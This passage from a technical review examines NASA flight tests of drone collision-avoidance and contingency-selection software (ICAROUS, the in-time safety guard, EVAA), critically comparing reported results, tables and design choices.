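| 20 s | 0 s | 20 s | 5 |
| 10 s | 10 s | 16 s | 6 |
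| 0 s | 20 s | 14.5 s | 6 |

The drone had to move another 1,000 feet sideways, which takes about 30 seconds at 10 metres per second. Even the first setting gave it only 20 seconds of warning plus about 9 more until the closest approach. Consiglio and colleagues conclude that this setting was effective in every encounter tested, but there were only five runs, and five successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

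In the remaining loss, the drone had reached 10 metres per second and then slowed to about half a metre per second, possibly because of the autopilot. The Cirrus was approaching at 54.5 metres per second. ICAROUS detected the conflict 21 seconds before the closest approach but found no heading that would help. At its low speed, the drone would have moved only 11 metres in that time. The software did find changes of speed and height that would have worked, but the decision logic could not yet use them. The drone slowly picked up speed, received its first usable heading 16 seconds before the closest approach, and passed 759 feet from the Cirrus.

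So the drone could have recovered by climbing, descending or speeding up, but not by using the decision logic's only fallback. The fault was in a part of the system that the proofs assumed worked correctly, so it did not contradict any theorem about the heading bands.

ISAAC also tested the radio link. Ordinary ADS-B on thousands of drones could overload the frequency that airliners use, so the team cut the Tempest's transmitter power from 40 watts to 1.3 and then 0.4. At 0.4 watts, the drone received 83% of the messages within 1,200 metres, which was enough for ICAROUS to manoeuvre. The Cirrus could detect the Tempest from at least 8 miles away. However, an earlier study that the team cites recommends 0.01 to 0.1 watts in busy airspace, which the team did not test in flight.

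The team worried more about long gaps in reception than about single lost messages. When the drone vibrated heavily, reception sometimes stopped for up to 10 seconds, during which the Cirrus and the drone would get 600 metres closer. Traffic from more than 50 miles away could also overload the receiver and cause it to drop the relevant aircraft.

Before the flights, the team simulated a much wider range of settings, with separation limits from 300 to 2,000 feet and alerting times up to 25 seconds, and used the results to choose what to fly. They describe the flights as validating the simulation, but the paper does not give simulated miss distances alongside the flown ones, so readers cannot tell how closely the two agreed.

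### Vertiport flights in 2022

NASA next used ICAROUS in research on air taxis. Its High Density Vertiplex project flew small drones as stand-ins for passenger aircraft around a vertiport, a landing site for many short flights. NASA named ICAROUS as the project's detect-and-avoid function, alongside Safe2Ditch, which picks a place for an emergency landing. The computer running this software had its own navigation unit, so it no longer relied on the autopilot for the drone's position, but its commands still had to go through the autopilot.

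Mcswain (2023), in *High Density Vertiplex Flight Test Report*, describes tests in which one drone made an emergency landing while another was on its way in. ICAROUS on the arriving drone had to keep 500 feet of horizontal distance whenever the two were within 100 feet of each other in height. Six of the sixteen runs produced full data:

| Run | Where the emergency drone landed | Distance when ICAROUS took over | Closest distance |
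|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Separate emergency site | 690 ft | 447 ft |
| 21 April, run 4 | Separate emergency site | 620 ft | 487 ft |
| 26 April, run 3 | Separate emergency site | 770 ft | 488 ft |
| 5 April | Vertiport | 620 ft | 407 ft |
| 21 April, run 2 | Vertiport | 760 ft | 519 ft |
| 26 April, run 4 | Vertiport | 940 ft | 471 ft |

The arriving drone came closer than 500 feet in five of the six. The distances come from the autopilots' GPS, not the receiver ICAROUS used, so a shortfall of 12 or 13 feet may be measurement error, but a shortfall of 93 feet probably is not. ICAROUS took control 14 to 24 seconds before the predicted loss of separation, so late detection is a less likely cause than it was in ISAAC.

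Mcswain reports that the team had installed part of ICAROUS incorrectly, so the detect-and-avoid functions sometimes did not get smooth and continuous data. He still judges that it performed as expected overall, which is generous given the numbers, though none of these encounters brought the drones near a collision. The table measures one faulty installation, so it is weak evidence about the algorithm. It also shows how easily verified software can miss its target when someone has to connect it to other systems.

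One run on 21 April showed a risk of depending on an autopilot, when a lost command turned a landing into a new hazard. The emergency drone had reached its landing site, and its onboard computer sent the command to land, but the autopilot never received it. The computer then stopped sending commands, as it would after a normal landing. This triggered the autopilot's own failsafe, which flew the drone back to its launch point, towards the arriving drone. The traffic avoidance handled this unplanned test well. ICAROUS on the arriving drone detected the change and made a second, larger turn, and the two drones stayed 487 feet apart.

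The vertiport landings also broke the assumption that a conflict-free path exists. The two landing pads were 100 feet apart and ICAROUS had to keep the drones 500 feet apart, so the arriving drone could not reach its pad without violating the limit. The team worked around this by having the emergency drone stop broadcasting its position once it began to descend. The other drone then resumed its approach. Mcswain acknowledges that the other drone would otherwise have kept evading, and that this was outside the intended use of ICAROUS. In real operations, an aircraft that stops broadcasting its position may still be in the way.

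*High Density Vertiplex* (Schaefer, Petty and colleagues, 2024) covers the project's follow-on flights and describes a planned alternative for emergency traffic. The flight plan includes a missed-approach route, checked by people in advance, that the arriving aircraft can take. For a crowded landing site, that seems a better fallback than a heading computed during the flight.

The crews had practised the 2022 manoeuvres in simulation. According to NASA, the simulator used a real autopilot running the same firmware as in flight, with artificial sensor data. A ground simulator can hardly match the aircraft more closely, but the flights still produced the unplanned return to launch. Mcswain's account of the encounters does not compare simulated distances with flown ones, so the accuracy of the simulation is unclear here too.

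### When both aircraft can manoeuvre

In ISAAC and the 2022 encounters, only one aircraft was avoiding the other. If both carry ICAROUS, each may turn, and two turns that would be safe separately can send the aircraft toward each other again. The aircraft could agree on their manoeuvres by radio, but Balachandran, Muñoz and Consiglio argue in *Implicitly Coordinated Detect and Avoid Capability for Safe Autonomous Operation of Small UAS* that this needs reliable links between vehicles and a standard protocol, which could make small drones much more expensive to deploy. Under implicit coordination, each aircraft chooses its own manoeuvre to be compatible with what the other will do. For example, both could follow a rule to turn right when they meet head-on. The aircraft then don't have to negotiate, but this works only if they all follow compatible rules.

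Drones whose routes cross can also avoid a conflict earlier by adjusting their arrival times. *Distributed Consensus to Enable Merging and Spacing of UAS in an Urban Environment* proposes that aircraft approaching an intersection form a network and broadcast the range of times at which each could arrive. They elect a leader, which helps ensure that they all have the same information, and each aircraft then schedules its own arrival. The method relies on radio links, which implicit coordination tries to do without. Other aircraft would have to avoid a drone without a working link as they would ordinary traffic.

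### State of the software

NASA publishes the ICAROUS code under its open-source agreement, so other groups can inspect and fly it. NASA's project page, *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems (ICAROUS)*, lists version 2.2.6, dated 3 January 2022, as the current release. The Ecosyste.ms index entry for the public code, *nasa/icarous*, gives April 2023 as the date of the last change.

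The index entry dates from August 2024, so it doesn't show whether NASA changed the code in 2025 or 2026. Humphrey and Muñoz put their repairs to the decision logic into an experimental version. Version 2.2.6 is older than their study, so software built on it may contain the faults they found.

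## Flight tests of automatic contingency choice for drones over cities

Safeguard's only last resort is to end the flight, regardless of what is below the drone. NASA's System-Wide Safety project, which began working on this problem in 2018, tested a safety system that chooses between continuing the flight, hovering, flying to a prepared landing site, and landing on the spot. Its designers intended it for small drones that deliver packages or survey cities, and eventually for air taxis.

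*Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of the guard that flew. It runs on its own computer, sends its findings to the operators on the ground, and acts by switching the autopilot's flight mode.

### From hazard to command

Each monitor watches one hazard and has a preset response:

| Hazard | Trigger | Response |
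|---|---|---|
| Poor navigation | Failure level of 6 satellites or 10 m of horizontal uncertainty | Land at once |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land at once |
| Fence | Safeguard predicts that a drone losing power now would cross it | Land at once |
| Lost pilot radio link | Signal pulse shorter than 950 microseconds | Fly to an assigned site and land |
| Obstacle | Mapped building or tree within 15.2 m | Hover |
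| Loss of control | Depends on its likelihood and on the people below | See the next table |

If several hazards occur together, landing immediately takes priority over landing at the assigned site, which takes priority over hovering. Hovering is meant to give the remote pilot time to take over.

The obstacle trigger is a fixed distance of 15.2 metres, whereas Safeguard's boundary moves outwards as the drone speeds up. The guard compares the drone's position with the map twice a second and issues recommendations once a second, so a response could come 1.5 seconds late. In that time, a drone covers about half of the trigger distance at 5 metres per second and nearly all of it at 10 metres per second.

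For loss of control, the guard estimates two probabilities. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, a 2022 paper by Ancel, Young and colleagues, explains how. A Bayesian network, which is a graph of linked conditional probabilities, combines data on wind, motors, battery and autopilot into a likelihood of losing control. NASA's own experts chose the probabilities that link these factors to a loss of control. A second model predicts where the drone would fall, then uses population density, shelter from roofs and the force of impact to estimate the chance of killing or seriously injuring someone. A table turns the two numbers into a response:

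| Likelihood of losing control | Casualty chance under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once |
| 10–50% | Continue | Assigned site | Assigned site | Land at once |
| 1–10% | Continue | Assigned site | Assigned site | Assigned site |
| Under 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Ask the operator, or continue |

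The categories are very coarse for a safety decision. A drone with a 40% chance of losing control and a 20% chance of a casualty if it does has an 8% chance of seriously hurting someone, yet the table lets it continue.

The second row is stranger, because the response changes from flying away to landing among the people as the crowd below gets denser. One argument for landing is that the crew's checklist set the final landing speed at half a metre per second, far gentler than a fall. But a 13-kilogram drone with eight spinning propellers is still dangerous at that speed, and the guard does not check for a clear spot.

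The selector, the part of the guard that sends the command, also computes its own response from the risk function's data. If this differs from the risk function's choice, the selector sends its own response. This protects against a fault in the risk function's choice, but not against bad data, because both responses are based on the same data.

### One flight, from the first alert to the landing

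On Flight 115, in spring 2023, a Tarot T18 drone with eight rotors followed a triangular route over open ground at Langley. The buildings and crowds existed only as map data. The team set the guard's wind input to a constant 8 metres per second, which kept its estimated likelihood of losing control at 10% or more. After each response, the pilot disconnected the guard with a switch, flew past the hazard and reconnected the guard.

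1. Flying east, the drone came within 15.2 metres of a virtual building, and the guard commanded a hover.
2. Further east, the predicted crash point fell inside a virtual crowd. The casualty estimate was in the 25–50% column, so the guard sent the drone to an assigned site.
3. After the turn to the northwest, another building led to another hover.
4. A second crowd led to another diversion.
5. The radio link to the ground station weakened. The autopilot's own failsafe started flying the drone to a landing site while the guard was still recommending no change. The pilot stopped the drone in a hover, waited about a minute for the signal to recover, and resumed the route.
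6. The drone approached a building and a crowd together. The guard chose the assigned site over the hover.
7. On the last leg, the battery estimate fell below its limit and the guard called for an immediate landing. The pilot disconnected it and hovered while the ground operator confirmed that the battery was low. The pilot then flew the drone back towards the launch point and landed it there.

All six of the guard's choices followed its rules, but the last rule looks too cautious. The fence enclosed a triangle with sides of about 600 metres. At the checklist's return speed of 7 metres per second, the drone could have crossed it in under 90 seconds, and 200 seconds remained. Landing on the spot was safe over an empty field, but the pilot's choice would have been much better over a street.

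The weak radio link in step 5 was a real fault, and it showed that two systems were competing for control of the autopilot. The 2022 design called for a hover when the ground-station link failed, but the crew's checklist had set the autopilot to return and land. Either plan is reasonable, but someone has to choose between them in advance.

### What changes with several fallbacks

With a single fallback, the guard only has to check whether that fallback still works. With several, the drone can recover as long as at least one of them does:

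**x is recoverable if, for some fallback i, φᵢ(t, x) ∈ C for every t ≥ 0**

This is the earlier condition with a separate path φᵢ for each fallback i. Adding fallbacks helps only if the guard picks one that works from the drone's current position. If the guard follows a fixed order of preference, it can pick a fallback that fails when another would have succeeded.

NASA checks part of this condition with the Autopilot Monitor, a small program built with the formal-methods tool Copilot. Before the selector sends a command, the monitor checks that the autopilot can carry it out. It always allows landing on the spot. Hovering requires healthy position and velocity data, and flying to the assigned site also requires valid coordinates. If navigation fails, the drone can therefore only land where it is.

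These checks show that the autopilot can enter the mode, but not that the manoeuvre will end safely. For an assigned landing, the autopilot climbs to a preset height, flies straight to the nearest site and descends. The checks don't cover obstacles on that path or whether the battery will last. In step 6, the guard switched from the hover to the other response because it ranked higher, although the building that had caused the alert was still there.

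As with ICAROUS, every response also needs a working autopilot. If the autopilot's regular status signal stops for more than 10 seconds, the guard treats this as an autopilot failure and raises the likelihood of losing control, but it can then only send a command to the same autopilot. Even Safeguard, which would normally end the flight, could only request a landing in these tests.

In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2022), Neogi, Young and Dill require the fallback, like the monitor, to meet the assurance level demanded of the function it protects. The tests did not meet this condition because they used ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot, to fly every fallback. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (2024), Ancel, Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a full version would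 need an independent, highly assured controller.

### The flight campaigns

The project tested the estimates first, then the choices, and only then let the guard control the drone:

| Period | Flights | What the guard did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | No total given | Estimated battery life, distance to obstacles and risk to people |
| August 2021 – July 2022 | 61 | Chose responses and recorded them |
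| July 2022 – October 2023 | 54 | Sent its choices to the autopilot |

The counts for the last two periods come from the 2024 paper by Ancel and colleagues. Moore and colleagues give lower counts, with 12 recorded-only flights in spring 2022 and nine flights with live commands in spring 2023, apparently because their report covers a narrower set of tests.

The early tests, on an eight-rotor DJI drone, showed that the risk calculation was fast enough to run on board. *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations* (Young, Ancel and colleagues, 2022) reports that it took about 50 milliseconds with a simple model of the drone's fall and 500 to 700 milliseconds with a detailed one. Battery prediction was harder because some inputs made the battery model unstable, and the team could not easily tell how much calibration errors would change the estimate of remaining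 flight time.

That weakness appeared again in a recorded-only flight on 16 March 2022, described by Ancel and colleagues. The guard's first choices followed the rules. It chose the assigned site when the likelihood of losing control was 10% and the casualty estimate was 31%. It chose to continue when the predicted crash point was on a roof that would have protected the people inside, and to hover when the drone was about 5 metres from a virtual building.

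Then the battery estimate dropped below its limit, which was set to 120 seconds at the time. The likelihood of losing control jumped to 100%, and the guard recommended landing at every later test point. The battery estimate still needed calibration to represent a fully charged battery. If the guard had been connected, it would have landed the drone between two virtual buildings, where the casualty estimate was 71%. The team had adjusted thresholds to provoke alerts, so this does not count as a measured false alarm, but it shows how one bad input can override all the others, because no response ranks above landing.

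For the flights with live commands, Moore and colleagues give detailed accounts of two and short crew notes on seven:

| Flight | Guard's commands | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Landing | Ground link lost |
| 96 | 1 landing, 3 hovers | Landing began as soon as the pilot engaged automatic flight |
| 97 | 2 hovers, 1 assigned site, 1 landing | None |
| 98 | Many, of all three kinds | Some commands delayed; an expected landing never came |
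| 102 | 2 assigned site | Ground-link failsafe |
| 112 | Several assigned site and landing | None |
| 113 | Several assigned site, 1 landing | Ground link lost twice |
| 114 | Several, of all three kinds | Low battery ended the flight |
| 115 | 2 hovers, 3 assigned site, 1 landing | Ground-link failsafe |

The most concerning flight was flight 98, in which the pilot hovered over the last waypoint, expecting the guard to command a landing, and eventually started one himself. The notes do not explain whether the guard missed a hazard or the crew expected the wrong response. In their 2024 paper, Ancel and colleagues report no significant delays or errors during testing, and say that the autopilot responded as expected "in almost all cases". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the notes on flight 98.

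The notes record only one of the nine flights, flight 102, in which a response commanded by the guard continued all the way to the ground. In the others, the pilot took over or the flight ended in another way. This was deliberate, because it allowed several encounters per flight and the team was not trying to test the autopilot after the mode change. The flights therefore provide evidence about how the guard chooses a response, but little about whether its fallbacks end safely.

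The flight tests are also weak evidence about timing. In flight 97, the pilot reconnected the guard when the drone was already over a dense virtual crowd and between two buildings. The guard correctly chose landing over hovering, but because the hazard was present before the guard could act, the flight did not test whether it would have intervened soon enough.

### Verification to NASA's software standards

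The risk function and the selector followed the Class C software standard, which is less demanding than Safeguard's Class B, and the 2022 design paper labels them "Non-Safety Critical". A Class B warning about the fence therefore had to pass through a Class C selector and an uncertified autopilot before the aircraft could respond. That is reasonable for research flights over an empty field, but for flights over people the selector would need to be developed at least as rigorously as the software that produces the warnings.

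Neogi and colleagues report that the team identified 472 relevant failures among more than 90,000 possible software cases, then removed duplicates to leave 92 for bench testing. The team ran these tests by replaying edited recordings of earlier flights through the software. The first pass exposed a design error. After correcting it, the team repeated all 92 tests successfully and had the results independently verified.

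The reduction to 92 relies on treating navigation, the radio links, power and loss of control as independent of one another. They are independent in the software model, so testing every combination would have added little information about the model. That independence may not hold on a real drone, because one electrical fault can disable several systems at once, as on the F-16 at Osan.

Only obstacles, people below and a low battery triggered live commands in flight. The team used simulation to test the response to failed navigation. The Autopilot Monitor never had to refuse a command in flight, so the evidence that it refuses correctly comes from the laboratory. Moore and colleagues were adding a routine that injects faults when the program starts, to check the monitor's refusals on each flying day.

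### Assurance efficacy

A designer with several possible fallbacks needs a way to compare them. Neogi and colleagues propose a measure called assurance efficacy, which is the amount by which a mitigation reduces the risk from a hazard during operation, compared with the same system without it. In symbols, for a mitigation m, an architecture a and a hazard h:

**AE(m, a, h) = risk from h without m − risk from h with m, in architecture a**

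The architecture matters because the same landing manoeuvre is worth less behind a monitor that detects the hazard late.

Their worked example has two hazards and two mitigations. The first mitigation greatly reduces the first hazard and barely affects the second, while the second mitigation moderately reduces both. Made-up risk scores show the difficulty:

| | Hazard 1, could kill | Hazard 2, could reduce safety margins | Total reduction |
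|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 100 | 40 | |
| Reduction from mitigation 1 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Reduction from mitigation 2 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The choice is easy if only one hazard is present. If both are, mitigation 2 gives the larger total reduction, but mitigation 1 might be the one that makes a fatal outcome survivable. Neogi and colleagues warn that adding the reductions can lead to the wrong conclusion about safety.

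They therefore propose only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of mitigations are not ranked against each other. Two mitigations are incomparable if they address different hazards, or if they reduce the same risk equally but one makes the hazard less likely and the other makes it less severe. This is a problem for NASA's own selector, which always puts landing at once ahead of flying to an assigned site. The two may well be incomparable, because landing at once mainly reduces likelihood, by shortening the time in which control could fail, while flying to an assigned site mainly reduces severity, by moving the drone away from people.

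Neogi and colleagues apply the idea to a small drone on a short trip. The drone has five possible responses: returning to base, landing at a prepared site, landing at an unprepared one, landing or ending the flight immediately, and holding position. The hazards are leaving the approved airspace, coming too close to people or structures, losing control, and losing a critical system such as power or navigation. Neogi and colleagues describe how the guard would select among the responses but do not calculate an efficacy for any of them. They are wary of risk estimates at this stage because nobody can validate them for aircraft and operations that are still concepts.

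Assurance efficacy is also meant to reflect how hard a mitigation is to verify, and its proposers suggest that complexity, uncertainty and inflexibility would count against a mitigation. But the definition has no term for verification effort. A landing routine that took ten years to verify would score the same as one that took a month, if both reduced the risk equally. Designers would do better to measure risk reduction and verification effort separately and compare them. For now, assurance efficacy can sensibly serve as a checklist for design discussions, but it is not yet a measurement.

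### From a test range to a city

Virtual buildings are a fair test of the selection software because it compares the drone's position with a stored map, whether or not the buildings are real. They also let the team fly in situations that would be reckless with people below. Ancel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the virtual hazards gave good verification but not full validation. The 2022 plan included a final stage on a second Langley range with real buildings, streets and pedestrians, but the flights they reported took place over ground without structures or people.

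Real buildings also block satellite signals. On an 8-kilometre route through Corpus Christi, Texas, Moore and colleagues checked two services' predictions of satellite visibility against more than 6,000 receiver readings. The predicted number of satellites was exactly right 60% of the time and within four 95% of the time. The guard's warning and failure levels are two satellites apart, so a flight planner could miss a failure if the prediction is off by four. The guard itself counts the satellites its receiver picks up, but some of those signals may have reflected off walls, which makes the position less accurate.

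Hazards in a city also tend to occur together. A drone beside a tower may have poor navigation, a weak radio link, gusts and an obstacle at once, with people below. The guard would then land it in the street, because landing is the only response that does not need navigation.

Nuisance interventions could also be frequent. The guard classes any wind above 5 metres per second as high, and in these tests high wind alone put the likelihood of losing control at 10%. If that setting were kept, the drone would divert in an ordinary breeze whenever the casualty estimate reached 25%. None of the accounts includes a rate of unnecessary responses, and these flights could not have measured one because they were designed to provoke alerts.

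The team avoided deliberately damaging the drone's motors or autopilot, so the tests did not cover the failures that matter most over a crowd. One such failure occurred by accident when a Tarot drone named Charlotte, which had supplied data from 44 flights, developed a fault that put it permanently out of service. Moore and colleagues later found that a program trained on normal flight data gave Charlotte steadily rising anomaly scores in the flights before its last. They do not report whether the same data would have crossed any of the guard's thresholds. At the time, the program was not connected to the guard, but the team planned to link them in flight tests later in 2024.

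## Simulator and flight tests of EVAA, which ranks several monitors

The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) ranks hazards, whereas the contingency system that NASA flew for city drones ranks responses and always puts landing at once first. EVAA runs separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and more, and any of them can request control of the aircraft. These requests can conflict. Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, gives an example in Aviation Week's podcast interview *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). One monitor requests a turn away from an aeroplane, while another requests a turn back towards it to avoid rocks on the other side.

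EVAA came out of the Traveler project, which Skoog says grew from three years of work paid for by internal NASA seed funding. He describes the long-term aim as a drone that answers an emergency call by planning its own trip, filing the flight plan and taking medical supplies to an injured person in the wilderness. No pilot would be available to resolve contradictory warnings.

### From a monitor's request to the autopilot

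When the aircraft nears a monitor's hazard limit, that monitor reports the manoeuvre it needs and the consequence it predicts if it does not get control. A central function, called the moral compass, compares the consequences and gives control to the monitor that predicts the most severe one. If no monitor reports a danger, the mission software keeps control of the aircraft.

The moral compass only picks the largest consequence value. Each monitor calculates its consequence using a separate set of weights, called the rules of behaviour. Skoog told Aviation Week that setting those weights is up to a regulator, or whoever else has authority over the area. The weights could also change along the route. His interviewer, Graham Warwick, described a delivery drone that crosses open country under one set of rules and adopts a city's privacy and noise rules when it reaches Tulsa.

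The industry standard for such guards, ASTM F3269, includes a function that manages the guard's inputs. In EVAA, Hook and Skoog replaced it with an integrity manager that also checks whether each component is working and whether the data fit the aircraft's motion. For example, an altimeter that shows a climb while GPS shows a descent should fail this check. Skoog's diagram of the second version adds checks on mission progress and monitor persistence, the latter presumably to catch a monitor that never gives up control.

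A second switch determines what happens when data or equipment degrade. Auto GCAS, from which EVAA grew, can then leave the flying to the pilot, but a drone has no pilot on board. Hook and Skoog therefore want the monitors to keep working in an emergency, even though the emergency functions may offer less certainty than the normal ones. For example, a drone gliding to a forced landing could still avoid a hill.

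Finally, a command coupler translates the chosen manoeuvre into commands that a particular autopilot accepts, so engineers can move the monitors to another aircraft by changing the coupler and the model of how the aircraft flies. But EVAA has the same weakness as ICAROUS, because the existing autopilot has to fly every fallback.

### One conflict, and how the ranking can choose badly

Skoog's slides rank three hazards for a drone. A collision in the air means loss of life, a collision with the ground means loss of property, and coming too close to another aircraft is a breach of the behaviour expected in shared airspace. Suppose that a drone is flying along a valley with a steep slope on its left, and a piloted aeroplane is converging from the right. If the monitors work separately, the encounter could go like this:

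1. The separation monitor reports first, because it has the widest limit. No other monitor has reported a danger, so the drone turns left.
2. The slope comes within the terrain monitor's limit. Property outranks behaviour, so the drone turns back to the right, towards the aeroplane.
3. The two aircraft are now close enough for the air-collision monitor to report. Life outranks property, so the drone turns left again and may hit the slope.

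The last choice is deliberate. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* explains that EVAA may let the drone be destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft. The drone can still survive if the terrain monitor takes over in time once the aeroplane has passed. Suppose the last turn leaves the drone 300 metres from the slope, flying straight at it at 25 metres per second. In a 30-degree bank its turning radius is v²/(g tan 30°), or 110 metres, so it must start turning away within 7.6 seconds. If the danger from the aeroplane lasts longer than that, the drone hits the slope.

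The three labels don't account for likelihood, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the aeroplane would outrank a 95% chance of hitting the slope. Most people would probably accept that ranking for an empty drone over an empty hillside. Over a town it could be the wrong choice, because a 115-pound drone can kill someone on the ground, which would make the label "loss of property" false.

This is a fault in the ranking and not necessarily in the architecture, since a monitor could include likelihood and the number of people below in the consequence it reports. NASA describes the moral compass as "weighing the odds of safety", which suggests that some version did this, but Skoog's three labels do not show how.

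Giving one monitor full control can also miss a manoeuvre that would satisfy the others. Suppose that in step 3 the drone could also climb above the aeroplane:

| Manoeuvre | Hits the aeroplane | Hits the slope | Comes too close | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | No | Yes | No | Loss of property |
| Fly straight on | Yes | No | Yes | Loss of life |
| Turn right | Yes | No | Yes | Loss of life |
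| Climb | No | No | Yes | Breach of behaviour |

If the air-collision monitor happens to prefer the left turn, the drone is lost for nothing. A better rule compares manoeuvres instead of monitors. If cᵢ(m) is the consequence that monitor i predicts for manoeuvre m, the guard should choose

**the m that minimises maxᵢ cᵢ(m)**

which here is the climb. Skoog's diagram of the second version includes a list of "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", which would give the guard the data for this kind of comparison.

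### Why not one monitor for everything

Skoog favors separate monitors mainly because they are easier to certify. He told Aviation Week that a single monitor covering every hazard would become complex, and as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was meant to oversee. A monitor with one task is small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. He added that pilots also handle one task at a time, checking the ground, then the traffic, and leaving broader planning for when nothing is urgent.

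Separate monitors are also easier to add. Skoog estimated that his team could get a new source of weather data running in the simulator in less than four weeks. By spring 2021 EVAA used the same collision-avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries, so adding a new hazard took only a few more lines.

The certification argument is good for individual monitors, but some of the complexity moves into their interactions. Skoog's diagram of the second version shows eight monitors, including ones for weather, privacy and avoiding people. These form 28 pairs that might conflict, and testing each monitor alone covers none of them. Hook and Skoog also argue that several simple systems are more robust than one complex one. The shared code weakens this argument, because a bug in it could disable the terrain and traffic monitors together.

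### Ground avoidance on a hobby-grade drone

NASA had already flown one of the monitors by itself. Around 2011, a team at the Dryden Flight Research Center, since renamed Armstrong, put the fighters' ground-avoidance software on DROID, a small model aircraft. Jack Ryan, the project's chief engineer, said in sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You're Looking For?* (2011) that the team wanted to show the software would work on "a simple, hobby-grade UAS" as well as on fighters costing millions of dollars.

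The team turned the software into an Android app and linked the smartphone running it to the drone's autopilot. In the final flights in May 2012, the aircraft flew toward rocky, mountainous terrain and ridgelines. The system consistently commanded a pull-up or a sharp turn in time, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012). NASA's *DROID* (2012) shows one of these maneuvers, a hard climbing turn to the right in front of a desert ridge.

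The press accounts omit the number of runs, but there were evidently many, since one of Skoog's slides shows a small drone on "flight 18, event 6", at 45 knots with a 100-foot buffer. Sorokowski, Skoog and two colleagues wrote the technical report, *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (2015). Three of the four worked for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing.

Small aircraft, like heavy transports, may be unable to climb over a ridge, so NASA's later version, the improved ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS), predicts several escape paths. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) lists them as straight ahead, left and right, with climbing, descending and level variants. The software compares each path with a terrain map that has a height about every 10 feet. It takes control when the last path that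 clears the terrain is about to become unusable.

The extra paths matter most for aircraft that climb poorly. A light aircraft flying at 45 metres per second towards a long ridge whose top is 150 metres above it needs 30 seconds to clear the top if it climbs at 5 metres per second, so it must start climbing 1,350 metres away. In a 30-degree bank its turning radius is about 360 metres, so a guard that can also turn may wait another kilometre, or 22 seconds, before intervening. That should greatly reduce nuisance interventions in mountain flying. The drawback is that only one escape is left by the time the guard acts, and the aircraft will hit the ridge if a gust or an error in the aircraft model makes that one fail too.

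### The 2017 flights

EVAA first flew with several monitors in 2017. Skoog lists the schedule for this first phase:

| Step | Completed |
|---|---|
| Requirements | November 2016 |
| Design | February 2017 |
| Code, and simulation with the flight hardware | March 2017 |
| Integrated verification | May 2017 |
| First EVAA flight tests | Began May 2017 |

Six months from requirements to flight is fast, which gives some support to the claim that small, separate modules are quick to build. Skoog's early plans included two small test drones, QR4 and Elissa, and several test ranges, from an indoor one to one in high-altitude wilderness.

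The software could follow waypoints, respect a geofence, avoid the ground and make a forced landing, which Hook and Skoog liken to the airliner landing on the Hudson River. Skoog's stated objective was to see how the monitors would affect each other "with no integration between monitors". The monitors did not coordinate their manoeuvres and were connected only through the central switch. The valley example has the same arrangement, so it was the right thing to test early.

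In one flight scenario in Skoog's slides, the drone follows its waypoints until it meets a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Control then passes between the waypoint follower, the geofence monitor and the ground-avoidance monitor. Skoog presents this as a successful resolution of conflicting requests. The slides do not report the number of flights, the distances from the obstacle or any failures.

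The 2017 tests therefore show that the switching could work in flight, but not how reliably. They also didn't test the hardest conflict, in which the moral compass must choose between a risk to a pilot and the loss of the drone, because this version had no monitor for other aircraft. Unlike a geofence or an obstacle, an aeroplane can also turn while the drone is avoiding it.

### Resilient Autonomy and the flights it lost

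The second phase was the Resilient Autonomy project, which NASA ran with the FAA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The team chose the HQ-90, a drone of about 115 pounds that takes off vertically like a quadrotor and then flies on a wing that spans nearly 15 feet. It can stay in the air for 12 hours or more and would carry radar and a receiver for other aircraft's position broadcasts.

NASA describes four software builds, each of which was to do more than the last:

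| Build | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | EVAA reads the sensors but cannot control the aircraft |
| 2 | A pilot or ground operator throws a switch, and EVAA flies an avoidance manoeuvre |
| 3 | EVAA avoids the ground and other aircraft automatically |
| 4 | Forced landing, geofences, keeping well clear of traffic, route replanning and health checks |

Nelson Brown, the project's chief engineer, said the second build's flights would measure how the aircraft and autopilot actually respond. The team would use the results to model how much space each manoeuvre needs, and the monitors would use those models to calculate when to act.

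The team was about to begin these flights when California's COVID-19 stay-at-home order stopped them, so the team moved the work to simulators in people's homes. For one demonstration to the Defense Department and the FAA, the software lead, Ethan Williams, flew the X-Plane simulator with a joystick from home while officials watched by video call. X-Plane produced the sensor signals, and EVAA, running on its flight hardware, interrupted him when it detected a hazard. In another simulated flight, a pilot evaluated iGCAS in a Cirrus SR22 light aircraft in the Sierra Nevada. At one point the display showed that the aircraft could not clear the terrain straight ahead or to the right but could still escape to the left.

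These runs tested the software and its hardware, but they could not replace the measurements that the second build was meant to supply, because a simulated aircraft turns exactly as its model predicts. If the model assumed a 30-degree bank at 25 metres per second but the real autopilot held only 20 degrees, every simulated run would still succeed, while the real drone's turning radius would be 175 metres instead of 110. The drone would fly 65 metres further towards the hill than the monitor allowed for, more than twice the 100-foot buffer from the earlier drone flight.

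### What the simulations found

NASA reports that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions in simulation at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones. The result is encouraging, but outsiders cannot check it because NASA does not say what the rate was, how many encounters there were or how the testers chose them.

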